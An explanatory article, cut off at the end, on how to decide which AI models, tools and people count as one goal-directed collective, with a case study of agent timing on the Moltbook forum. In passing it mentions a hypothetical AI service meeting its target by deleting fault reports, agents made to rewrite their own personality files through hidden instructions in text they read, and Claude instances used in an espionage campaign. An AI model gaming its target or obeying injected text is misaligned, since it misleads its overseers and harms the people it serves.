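# The boundary problem: deciding which AI systems and humans form a goal-directed collective

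## What is the boundary problem?

The boundary problem is the problem of deciding which AI systems, people, tools and machines to count as one group before asking whether that group pursues a goal. It arises wherever many parts act together, such as in companies, ant colonies, markets and, more recently, services where several AI models pass work to one another under loose human supervision. Usually, more than one grouping is reasonable.

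Political theorists use the same name for a different question, which is who belongs to the group that may decide a matter by vote. Consciousness researchers use it for the question of why a single experience has the limits it has and which part of the physical world corresponds to it.

A *component* is anything that could be included in a collective or left out, such as a running model, a person, a tool, a data store or a machine. A *candidate collective* is a set of components that someone proposes to treat as one unit, and it is a collective only if it pursues a goal as a unit. The *boundary* separates the components inside from everything else, which is the surroundings. To be *goal-directed* is to act in ways that tend to bring about some outcome, and to adjust when circumstances get in the way, as a dog does when it goes around a fence to reach a bone but a falling stone does not. An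 *agency test* is any procedure for judging whether, or how far, a candidate collective is goal-directed.

AI safety researchers worry that several modest systems might together pursue a goal that none of them pursues alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with actor-critic programs, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward an action will bring. The actor adjusts its choices to get a high prediction, while the critic adjusts its predictions to match the reward that actually arrives. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but the pair does, so someone who examined either part alone would miss the pair's goal. Designers of these programs intend this result, so the goal does not arise by accident.

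Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) that developers focus too much on the capabilities of single models and so underestimate what agents can do when they interact with each other, people and their environment. The position paper proposes mechanisms by which interaction could give agents these additional capabilities, but it does not measure how often this happens.

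### A service with nine components

A company might run a software-repair service in which a human manager sets a target, such as repairing every reported fault within a day. A planning model splits the work into tasks and posts them on a shared task board. Four worker instances of one model, all with the same weights (learned parameters), take tasks from the board and write patches. A test server runs each patch, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects it. There are 502 ways to choose two or more of these nine components as a candidate collective. Most are implausible, such as the test server, one worker and the manager, but a fair number are plausible.

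What counts as an input or an action depends on which boundary one picks. The table shows the same five events under two plausible boundaries.

| Event | Boundary around the planning model and four workers | Boundary around all nine components |
|---|---|---|
| The planning model posts a task | Output | Internal traffic |
| The test server reports a failure | Input | Internal traffic |
| The reviewer rejects a patch | Input, and an obstacle | Internal correction |
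| The manager changes the target | Input | Internal change |
| Customers receive the repaired program | A later effect in the surroundings | Output |

A test for agency examines a system's inputs, outputs and actions, which are undefined until someone has chosen which AI systems and humans the system includes.

Formal tests make the choice of boundary explicit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from a diagram of variables and the causal links between them. The user names some variables as candidate decisions and others as the target. The test then measures how much better one can predict the decisions by assuming they serve some aim concerning the target than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right with equal chance. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always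 does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

For the repair service, the candidate decisions could be one worker's patches or everything that the planner and all four workers do, and the test does not determine which to use. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "highly dependent on which variables we choose", and they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that no goal exists. The maximum score also rises with the number and size of the decisions, so the raw scores for one worker and for the whole service are not directly comparable.

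Other researchers take the unit as given. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures, uses "agent" to mean a predefined set of nodes in a network. It acknowledges that a more fundamental account would need a way to find which subset of a larger network is the agent.

Counting or leaving out a single component can change whether a system appears to have a goal, as a thought experiment from physics shows. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, ties goals to falling entropy, where many possible starting states lead to few final ones, as when a football that could be anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. She applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper between two chambers of gas who lets molecules through in one direction only, so that they all end up on the left wherever they began. An observer who counts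 only the gas sees its entropy fall and may say that the gas tends to shrink, as though that were its goal. An observer who also counts the demon and its memory, which records where each molecule came from, finds that the entropy has stayed constant and sees no goal to ascribe.

Samengo's standard is lenient because any local fall in entropy meets it. Under a stricter test, the gas might not have counted as having a goal. She still thinks some boundaries are better than others. If the demon stopped working on weekends, for example, describing the gas as tending to shrink would start to give wrong predictions.

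### Conditions of agency, and the frame they need

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent. *Individuality* means that the system is distinct from its environment and draws that distinction itself. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of activity. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow nearly the same path, but the diver's own movements started the descent. *Normativity* means that the activity can succeed or fail by the system's own goals or norms. A Parkinson's tremor comes from within the patient's body but is not an action, because it serves no such goal or norm. Conversely, a kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one who acts. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

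Individuality comes before the other two conditions, because without a distinct system there is nothing to be active or to have norms. Barandiaran and colleagues note that an observer can in principle draw a boundary anywhere. One can call a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp "the workplace" because the grouping is useful to the person who works there, but nothing in the objects holds them together as a unit. If a system were an individual only because an observer had marked it off, that observer would also have to be an individual, marked off by another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require an agent to mark itself off, as a living cell does by continually rebuilding its membrane. Gas in a container does not meet this condition in their list of cases, so Samengo's gas would not be a problem for their account. *A Mathematical Formalization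 of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the argument, then leaves the boundary aside to explain how a system initiates an action.

The requirement may be too strict to help with AI systems. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that people usually call robots agents only because the parts are bolted together or because the designer judges the whole by its usefulness. The repair service seems to fail the requirement too, since the company put the nine components together and can take them apart, and nothing in the service keeps it distinct from the rest of the firm. Even if one concludes that the service contains no agent apart from the two people, it would be just as much of a problem if it met its one-day target by deleting fault reports, and an investigator would want to know which components had caused that. Someone outside the service then has to decide where its boundary lies.

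In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues, reinforcement-learning researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, start from this position. They split the older account's normativity condition in two, having a goal and adapting one's outputs to one's inputs in pursuit of it, which brings the total to four conditions. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

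One choice is where to draw the boundary, which determines what is inside the system. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could include the random-number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. This choice can change things engineers care about, such as which policy is optimal.

The analyst must also choose a reference object for deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions, such as a set of causal variables. The analysis may find an agent with one plausible set and none with another.

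A frame must also contain a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock aims to roll downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero.

The remaining choice is which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if responding differently to different inputs is enough, but not if the rule that determines its responses must change.

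Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and they give no formal proof or exact mathematical definition of a frame. They also anticipate an objection to the part about boundaries. Someone who moves the boundary is talking about a different system, so it is hardly surprising that the verdict may differ. They reply that the thesis does not rest on the boundary alone, since the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

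The objection matters to the boundary problem because it shows that "the planner and workers do not pursue this goal" and "all nine components do" can both be true. Reporting either one as the conclusion about "the system" would therefore be a mistake.

Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They mention one candidate, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. Until this is settled, an interested party can draw the boundary to get the verdict they want. Rules based on how the components are connected, or on where a goal explains most, might prevent this, but those rules also need a defence. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because a score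 measures only how well a formal model fits the system. Even if that is right, some boundaries can still be better than others. Investigators who state their frames can check each other's results and compare how well each frame predicts what the components do next.

### Four questions in one

Drawing a boundary means answering four questions, and the repair service raises all of them.

One part of the boundary problem is deciding which models and people belong to the collective. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that the unit for any reported result should be the model, its harness (the software around it, such as prompts, memory and retry logic), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. Under this proposal, the manager counts as part of the delegating user, but customers who only feel the effects do not. The reviewer is harder to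 place if she approves patches but did not set the task. It is also unclear how to count the workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen instances of Anthropic's model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goal.

Published definitions don't clearly settle which tools, memory and machines belong to the collective. Miehling and colleagues assign tools, including computational resources, to the agents, but they put infrastructure, including computers, in the environment. The test server fits both descriptions. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes groups of agents in which the planner holds the task breakdown, the solver a draft, the reviewer the criticism and the memory the current state. If the repair service works this way, leaving out the task board removes part of the group's knowledge.

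The boundary could be drawn at several levels. A single worker sits inside the group of four, which sits inside the group that includes the planner, and so on up to the company and the market it sells in. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, points out that one can find statistical boundaries at every scale, around a cell, an organ and an organism, and that the mathematics doesn't determine which of them encloses the agent. He also asks whether a trader with an AI assistant is one agent or a hybrid. The upper levels can also extend outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes links inside one organisation, which that organisation controls, from links to agents on the open web, which may have no governance at all. If the planner hands a task to an ungoverned agent on the open web, a natural candidate collective includes something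 that nobody in the company is responsible for.

Deciding what belongs to a collective also requires choosing a period of time. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that one must be able to identify an entity across time before attributing a sequence of actions and perceptions to it, and that this seems necessary for any goal to show. Many methods find a structure at each moment but have no sure way to match structures between moments when similar ones collide. Identity over time is also hard to track in AI services, where a worker instance may end with its task, the planning model may receive new weights, and the reviewer may change with the shift. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical agent whose weights, instructions and conversation change one after another, and raises the question of when the original ceases to exist. A short period avoids most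 of these problems but can hide the goal. As Samengo notes, one trip does not show that a car drives itself; the starting point and the traffic have to vary. Ten minutes of the repair service might include one patch and no setbacks, while a year would include many setbacks but might outlast every instance running at the start.

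## How far does the verdict depend on where the line is drawn?

Investigators could test whether the repair service, or some part of it, has the goal of keeping its backlog of faults small. Suppose they pick a candidate collective and freeze everything outside it, so that each outside component gives the same response whatever happens. A frozen test server returns no results, a frozen reviewer approves every patch, and a frozen worker writes nothing. The investigators add fifty fault reports in the morning. A day later, they check the repairs and reopen any report whose repair doesn't work. The trial succeeds if fewer than ten reports are then open. They run ten trials on each candidate, and a candidate passes if at least eight succeed.

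The numbers in the table are fictional. Each row adds something to the row above.

| Candidate collective | Components | Successes in ten trials | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Planner, four workers, task board | 6 | 6 | Fail |
| The same, plus the test server | 7 | 9 | Pass |
| The same, plus the reviewer | 8 | 9 | Pass |
| The same, plus the manager | 9 | 9 | Pass |

The planner alone fails because it can't write patches. It can merge duplicate reports, which was enough in one trial because so many of the fifty were duplicates. The planner, workers and board do better together, but without test results the workers can't tell which of their patches are broken. Investigators who stopped at either of these groups would find too little evidence of the goal, but would find enough if they added the test server. Some of the difference between 6 and 9 successes could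 be luck, since a group that succeeds three times in four on average would pass a ten-trial test only about half the time.

The reviewer makes no difference to the score. The group of eight passes only because the other seven components pass without her, so the result is no evidence that she belongs to a collective with this goal. It doesn't show that she is useless either, since she may be catching security holes, which the test doesn't count. To exclude idle members, investigators could remove each component in turn and keep only those whose removal lowers the score. But this method fails when components can replace each other. If three workers can handle fifty faults, removing any one of the four workers leaves the score unchanged, so all four look idle, even though the score would collapse without any workers.

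A larger candidate also leaves less outside it to freeze. When all nine components are inside, the number of fault reports is the only outside condition the investigators still control. If they also counted the customers as members, a sudden rise in reports would come from within the group, and if the group included everything, it would have no outside circumstances to adjust to.

Moving the manager inside the boundary leaves the score at 9 but changes whose goal this is. With the manager outside, the one-day target is an instruction. If the manager relaxed it to a week and the other eight components let the backlog grow, their goal would be better described as doing what the manager asks. With the manager inside, the group would be changing its own goal. The test can't distinguish these cases because nobody changes the target during a trial, but the difference would matter to someone deciding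 whether to replace the manager or the software.

### A pair that maximises reward when neither part does

The same thing happens in the actor-critic programs that Jørgensen and colleagues use as their example, where it can be proved. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analysed a version with a single decision. They define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently, so they alter how the world works and see which parts adapt.

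In their version, the critic predicts the reward for every action. The actor's score is the predicted reward for the action it picks. The critic's score is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is that prediction, so the critic scores highest when its prediction is exactly right.

Suppose one action leads to a green room 30% of the time and a second does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, each leads to a grey room. The green room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the grey room with probability 0.2. The first action has an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the second has 0.76. A perfect critic predicts these values, so the actor picks the second action.

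Now someone changes the green room so that it gives a reward with probability 0.1. The first action is worth 0.17 and the second 0.12, so the first is now better. If the critic is frozen, it still predicts 0.76 and the actor keeps picking the second action. If the critic can update, its predictions change and the actor switches to the first action. The actor alone does not respond to a change in the rewards, and the critic alone only changes its predictions, but together they do what a single reward-maximiser would do.

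Kenton and colleagues found two agents with different goals when they included all the variables. They also drew a coarser diagram, with a single agent whose goal is the reward, and called it accurate but less detailed. The choice of diagram matters for safety. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent seems reasonable, but it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or its reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong.

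Jørgensen and colleagues supplied the missing proof that the coarser diagram was legitimate. They showed that a model containing only an action, a state and a reward picks the same action as the actor-critic pair for every setting of the probabilities. The proof assumes a single decision and a critic that predicts perfectly. A half-trained critic would make mistakes, so describing the pair as a reward-maximiser would be only approximately right.

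Two components can want the same thing and still not count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two players who each respond as well as possible to the other's choice can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each instead expects the other to respond to its own choice, they both choose 1 and the pair can count as one agent.

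Kenton and colleagues' procedure sorts decisions by the goal they serve, so it handles shared goals poorly. When they applied it to a game in which a human and a robot have the same goal, it assigned all four decisions to a single agent, which they consider an error. So two tests could disagree about the same pair, even with the boundary fixed.

The verdict can also depend on whether the candidate includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone rewires a thermostat's heater to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. The workers in the repair service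 are a less clear case because they can still adjust by reading test results. An investigator who wanted to include their training would have to include the model's developer in the collective.

### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined which quantities in reinforcement learning depend on the boundary. A program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before passing it to a neural network. The shrinking can count as part of the program or part of the game. The program plays the same way either way, but the best possible way to play may differ, because a player who sees the full image can react to details lost in the shrinking.

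In one of Jiang's examples, a game reaches one of two states, A or B, and the player then presses one of two buttons. One button pays in state A and the other in state B. The player's earlier moves set the probability of state A between 50% and 100%. A player who can see the state presses the right button either way, so the earlier moves don't matter. A player who can't see it should press A's button and use the earlier moves to make A as likely as possible. If a processing step discards the information about the state, the best policy depends on whether that step counts as part of the player or part of the game. Recordings of the first player would be useless for teaching the second to aim for A, because the first player had no reason to do so.

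According to Jiang, the optimal policy and the optimal value (the reward that policy earns) depend on the boundary. The average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting points does not, since one can measure it by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends.

Moving the boundary can also change what a theorem guarantees. Jiang considers a program with only one available action, which pays 1 in one situation and 0 in another. The two situations are equally common, and the program predicts 0.5 every time. If we count them as different situations, each prediction is wrong, and a standard theorem guarantees only that the program will earn at least −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. If we count them as one situation with a random reward, the prediction is right and the theorem guarantees 0.5, which is what the program earns on average in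 both cases.

In Proposition 10, Jiang shows that no procedure can reliably tell from a limited set of ordinary records whether the right prediction rule is among those a program can learn. Abel and colleagues cite the proposition as showing that the optimal policy depends on the boundary, which is a different claim. The proof compares a world where rewards are coin flips with one where each situation has a fixed reward. If no situation appears twice in the records, the two worlds look the same. Someone who could replay a situation several times could tell them apart, so investigators have a reason to rerun a service under controlled conditions if they can.

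A test that scores a system by how close it comes to the best policy would depend on the boundary in the way Jiang describes, but the backlog test doesn't use a best policy. If nobody froze anything, the number of open faults at the end of the day would be the same wherever the investigators drew the line. The scores in the table differ because the investigators froze different components for each boundary.

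### Drawing the line to get a verdict

A person could find a score in the table to suit almost any purpose. A company that wanted to deny that its software had goals could report only the planner's score, and someone who wanted to blame the reviewer could report the score for the group of eight. A boundary is gerrymandered if its only merit is that it gives a particular verdict, and there are several ways to draw such a boundary.

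One way is to pad a group that passes with members who do nothing. If the company had twenty components and only the original seven mattered, one could add any selection of the other thirteen and the group would still pass. That gives 8,192 passing groups, all of which pass because of the same seven components. Someone could then choose a group that includes whoever they wanted to accuse.

Another mistake is to pick the members after seeing who helped. Suppose twenty unrelated trading programs buy or sell at random each day, and the price of some stock rises three days in a row. On average, 2.5 of the programs will have bought on all three days. Someone could group them afterwards and say they worked together to push up the price. On the fourth day, each is as likely to sell as to buy, so the mistake would show up in new data.

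Incident investigators can make this mistake in good faith, because they often use the same logs to identify who was involved and then to argue that those involved had a common goal.

The number of possible groups makes the problem worse. A group without the goal that brings the backlog down by luck in half of its trials will still succeed at least eight times out of ten about 5.5% of the time. If we round this to 5%, about 25 of the 502 groups of two or more components will pass by chance even if none has the goal. With twenty components there are 1,048,555 such groups, and about 52,400 would pass. An investigator who tried enough groups and reported one that passed could make almost any service look like an agent.

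Most of these groups overlap, but this doesn't change the expected number of false passes, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages even when the parts are related. Overlap does change how the false passes are distributed. If the 502 results were independent, at least one false pass would be nearly certain. If the groups overlapped so much that they all passed or failed together, there would be a 5% chance of 502 false passes and a 95% chance of none. Real services will be somewhere in between. Investigators can correct for the number of groups they tried, or choose the group in advance.

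### Counties and regions

Geographers have known for decades that their results can depend on how they divide up a map. They call this the modifiable areal unit problem. A simple example is an invented square territory with four counties of equal population.

| County | Residents over 60 | Votes for the Blue Party |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 10% | 40% |
| North-east | 20% | 60% |
| South-west | 30% | 30% |
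| South-east | 40% | 50% |

Across the four counties, there is no correlation between age and votes for the Blue Party. But the same residents and votes can show a correlation in either direction if we merge the counties into two regions. If we merge them into north and south, older residents make up 15% of the north and 35% of the south, and the party gets 50% of the vote in the north and 40% in the south, so it seems to do worse where people are older. If we merge them into west and east, older residents make up 20% of the west and 30% of the east, and the party gets 35% of the vote in the west and 55% in the east, so it seems to do better where people are older.

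Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor made the problem famous in 1979. They grouped Iowa's counties in many ways and found that the same county data could produce a positive or negative correlation between the share of elderly voters and the share of Republican voters, depending on the grouping. Someone measuring whether AI agents coordinate could likewise get opposite results by averaging the agents' behaviour by team in one analysis and by task in another.

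The comparison with Openshaw and Taylor's counties has limits. Most ways of merging the counties into regions have no special justification, but the components of a repair service send each other messages and orders, which may make some groupings more justified than others.

### Goals and variables that fit anything

An interested party can also keep the same members and choose a goal so loose that anything qualifies. Jørgensen and colleagues count a component as an agent if it always picks an option that does best by some measure of success. If the measure gives every outcome the same score, all options tie for best, so every component qualifies, even a crashed test server. Abel and colleagues mention one such measure, a reward that is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that treating something as an agent with a constant goal produces no false predictions, but no informative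 ones either.

They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent, which must also respond differently to the same inputs for at least two ways the rest of the system could work. A crashed server fails this condition, and a planner that splits up tasks differently when someone installs slower workers meets it.

This is only a partial reply, because the condition requires behaviour to change but doesn't require the change to serve the goal. Suppose the company installs a different version of the test server's software whenever it replaces the planning model. The server then responds differently to the same patch depending on which planner is installed. It therefore counts as a non-trivial agent with a constant goal, because any behaviour serves such a goal equally well. Investigators would also have to restrict which goals are allowed, or ask whether the goal helps to predict behaviour they haven't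 yet seen.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no component in a group changes its way of responding when the rest of the system changes, the group isn't a non-trivial agent either. But a group with one component that does change can still qualify, even if it also includes many that don't.

The proof requires the description of the group to keep different inputs separate. Lumping inputs together can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a script might always close minor fault reports and leave serious ones open. If an analyst records only that "a report arrived", the share of reports the script closes will fall when serious faults become a larger proportion of the reports. The script will seem to have changed its policy, although its rule is the same.

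Leaving variables out has similar effects. Kenton and colleagues note that if a real goal is missing from a model, their method labels whatever influences it as the goal, and if a decision is missing, it labels whatever the decision affects as decisions. If workers were trying to satisfy customers and the analyst recorded only the number of closed reports, the method could label closing reports as their goal. That would be a serious mistake if the workers would never close a report dishonestly.

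The verdict can also depend on how an analyst writes down the same facts, as MacDermott and colleagues show with their mouse example. Kenton and colleagues' method uses *mechanism variables*, which represent how a part works, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a direction, as well as variables for what happens on one occasion. The method finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables, but none if essentially the same model is written without them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining their measure on ordinary causal models, which don't need to distinguish the two kinds of variable.

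Kenton and colleagues advise that each variable should represent something the analyst cares about and knows how to measure and change. Its possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and the value of one variable should never logically rule out a value of another. "Team spirit" would be a bad variable for the repair service because it isn't clear how anyone would set it to a particular level. "Faults open at midnight" and "faults open for more than a day" would both be fine, but a service could do well on one and badly on the other, and the advice doesn't settle which to use. It also doesn't settle how detailed the model should be, which Kenton and colleagues say may affect whether one finds an agent at all.

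## Which people belong to the collective?

The backlog trials can't show whether the manager or the reviewer belongs to the collective, so an investigator has to look at what each of them does. A person can set the goal, configure the system once, prompt it for each action, approve its actions, review its work afterwards, own it or benefit from it.

One reasonable approach is to ask whether each person's choices, over the period under study, change in response to what the other components do, and whether those changes help bring about the outcome. Someone who meets both conditions has a good claim to be a member. Someone who shaped the group earlier but no longer responds to it is an outside cause, and everyone else is part of the surroundings.

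| Role | Example from the repair service | Likely place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The manager names the one-day target and goes on holiday | Outside cause |
| Configuring once | An engineer writes the planner's instructions before launch | Outside cause |
| Prompting act by act | The manager tells the planner which fault to take next | Member |
| Approving | The reviewer must accept each patch before customers receive it | Member |
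| Reviewing afterwards | An auditor reads some of the patches at the end of the year | Surroundings, unless the findings change the work within the period |
| Owning | Shareholders hold the company that runs the service | Surroundings, unless they step in |
| Benefiting | A customer gets a working program | Surroundings |

The manager is a member if he looks at the backlog every morning and tightens or relaxes the target. If he sets the target and leaves, he is not a member, because the other eight components would carry on in the same way after he resigned. Membership also depends on the period considered. An engineer who rewrites the planner's instructions every month looks like an outside cause over a week and a member over a year.

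The reviewer is harder to classify than it appears in the table. If every patch in a week is good, she approves them all, and the records look the same as if nobody had read them. Her membership depends on whether she would reject a bad patch, which an investigator can test by submitting one. It also depends on the goal. Blocking patches that contain security holes slows the repairs down, so she is an obstacle if the goal is only to keep the backlog small, but a member if the goal is to keep it small with safe repairs.

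### The people behind Moltbook

Investigators often don't know who plays which role. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum whose rules allow only AI agents to post, opened in late January 2026. Anyone could see the agents' posts but not what their owners had done to produce them. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to files and websites and wakes it on a schedule. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file. Another file, supplied by Moltbook, contains suggested topics and an instruction to wait at least four hours between visits.

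Within days, agents on Moltbook seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Many observers treated the agents as a society and the humans as its audience. Then researchers at the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts operated them, roughly 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent, so some posts may have involved no AI.

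Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts these discoveries and tries to use the timing of posts to measure how much of the activity humans influenced. An agent that its owner leaves alone wakes at set intervals, looks at the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so irregular gaps between posts would suggest human involvement.

For each agent, Li measured the gaps between consecutive posts and discarded gaps of under a second as duplicates. Li left out comments because an agent can reply immediately when someone mentions it, whatever its schedule. The score is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.5. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign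 that the agent ran by itself and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

The data covered fourteen days and contained 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Only 9,838 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score. Of these, 15.3% leaned towards autonomous operation, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The human-influenced group had 5,387 agents, about 10% of the total. The method can't classify the 82% of agents that posted fewer than five times.

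Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and none of these agents was clearly a regular poster. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion started with irregular posters. The first anti-human post came from an agent that scored 0.88, in the unclear range. Li could not classify the first posters on the other two themes, secret languages and the phrase "my human", from their timing. Moltbook's file of suggestions contained that phrase, so the people who wrote the file were an outside cause of some of what the agents posted.

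### Testing the timing method

Li had no list of agents known to be under human control, so the main check relied on an unplanned outage. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for about 44 hours according to the paper, and when it returned on 3 February, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people were controlling the irregular posters and came back quickly.

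The paper undermines this check by also giving a contradictory explanation of the restart. It reports that the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after it, and explains that scheduled agents returned before the human operators because they needed no manual work. The dates are also inconsistent. The times in the methods section, from 31 January to 3 February, give about 68 hours offline, while 44 hours would fit the 1 February start given in the introduction. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain. Even if the 87.7% figure is right, it shows which owners logged in again quickly, not who had prompted the posts.

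The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days, except for one 44-hour gap while the site was down, would score about 1.1 and count as human-influenced. The paper's method removes very short gaps but not this long one. When Li scored agents over short windows instead, the autonomous share for 7–10 February was 39.3%, far above the 15.3% for the whole period. Li explains that agents can look regular over a few days and irregular over two weeks, but the long gap could also account for some of the difference.

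An agent can also wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts at a random half of its wakings, its score will tend towards 0.7, which is in the unclear range. If it posts more rarely, its score gets closer to 1 but doesn't tend to exceed it. This gives some support to the upper cut-off, but it also means the whole unclear group could be agents that nobody prompted.

Agents that post in bursts can exceed 1 without any prompting. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents over a month and found that they tended to post more after receiving many upvotes, especially the more popular agents. That alone would make the gaps between their posts uneven. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, gives a more direct counter-example. It examined 100 of the most active agents and classed 99 as irregular, although most acted at intervals of under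 four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These figures include comments, so they don't reproduce Li's test exactly, but they show that a plainly automated agent can be very irregular.

If irregular timing revealed human involvement, we would expect it to occur alongside other signs of that involvement. Li looked for promotional language, phrases announcing that a task was complete, and owner accounts that seemed disposable. Neither the content signals nor the ownership signals were significantly associated with timing (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1, was 0.04 for both). Li takes this to mean that each signal captures a different aspect of human involvement, since an owner could schedule advertisements or write philosophy by hand. It could equally mean that timing is a poor measure of human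 involvement. A comparison of topics gives the method more support, because irregular posters wrote more of the spam.

Other researchers have found signs of both people and automation. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, cite earlier work in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. But activity would also peak then if many agents ran on computers that their owners switched off at night. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, used sub-second timestamps to identify three agents whose patterns she says rule out a human puppeteer. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports activity consistent with substantial automation but does not verify that the accounts were non-human, so it limits its conclusions to the text.

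Very regular timing is fairly good evidence that a machine is posting, but irregular timing is weak evidence of a person. The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of classifiable agents that posted irregularly. It is still unknown how many of them had people prompting them.

### What the owners did

Regular posting doesn't show that the owner is outside the collective either. If someone writes a personality file, starts the schedule and never returns, the agent will post regularly and the timing method will classify it as autonomous, even if the file determines everything it talks about.

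*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts on X and found that agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. The resemblance could come from deliberate instructions or from everyday use, in which the agent picks up its owner's language and interests. But Feng and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored their declared personalities. In their study, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments passed a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings of personality and text would pass. Both findings could be true if owners influence their agents mainly through conversation and source material, and little through the agents' public descriptions.

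Owners would be members if they kept responding to their agents, but neither study shows whether they do. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. They had already measured how varied and distinctive each agent's output was, using data up to June 2026. Owners of agents with more varied output tended to supply wide-ranging material and to change it when the agent became repetitive. Other owners also noticed repetition but cared less about avoiding it. Intervening more often did not by itself distinguish the two groups.

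By the standard above, an owner who changes the material in response to dull output belongs to a collective with the agent, and the collective's goal is to keep the output interesting. An owner who configured the agent in January and forgot about it is an outside cause. The interviews can't show how common either kind of owner is, because Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 people, all men and most with technical backgrounds, and selected agents partly for their novelty.

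People other than the owner can configure an agent. As Lewis explains, an OpenClaw agent's personality file sits on the owner's computer or a virtual machine. Someone else can still get the agent to edit this file by hiding instructions in text it reads. An investigator who counted only the registered owner would then miss the person who last set the agent's goal.

A single owner with many agents may be a much tighter group than Moltbook as a whole, and so a better candidate for a collective. Li found that when one agent on Moltbook commented on another's post, the other returned the interaction only about 1% of the time. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early part of the data, and when two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four, though the variety of their comments could also point to several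 operators. Either way, the four accounts and whoever ran them are a more plausible collective than one account alone.

### A different division of labour

In a 2025 espionage campaign, people did little of the work but made most of the important choices. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign, which the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used instances of Claude against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

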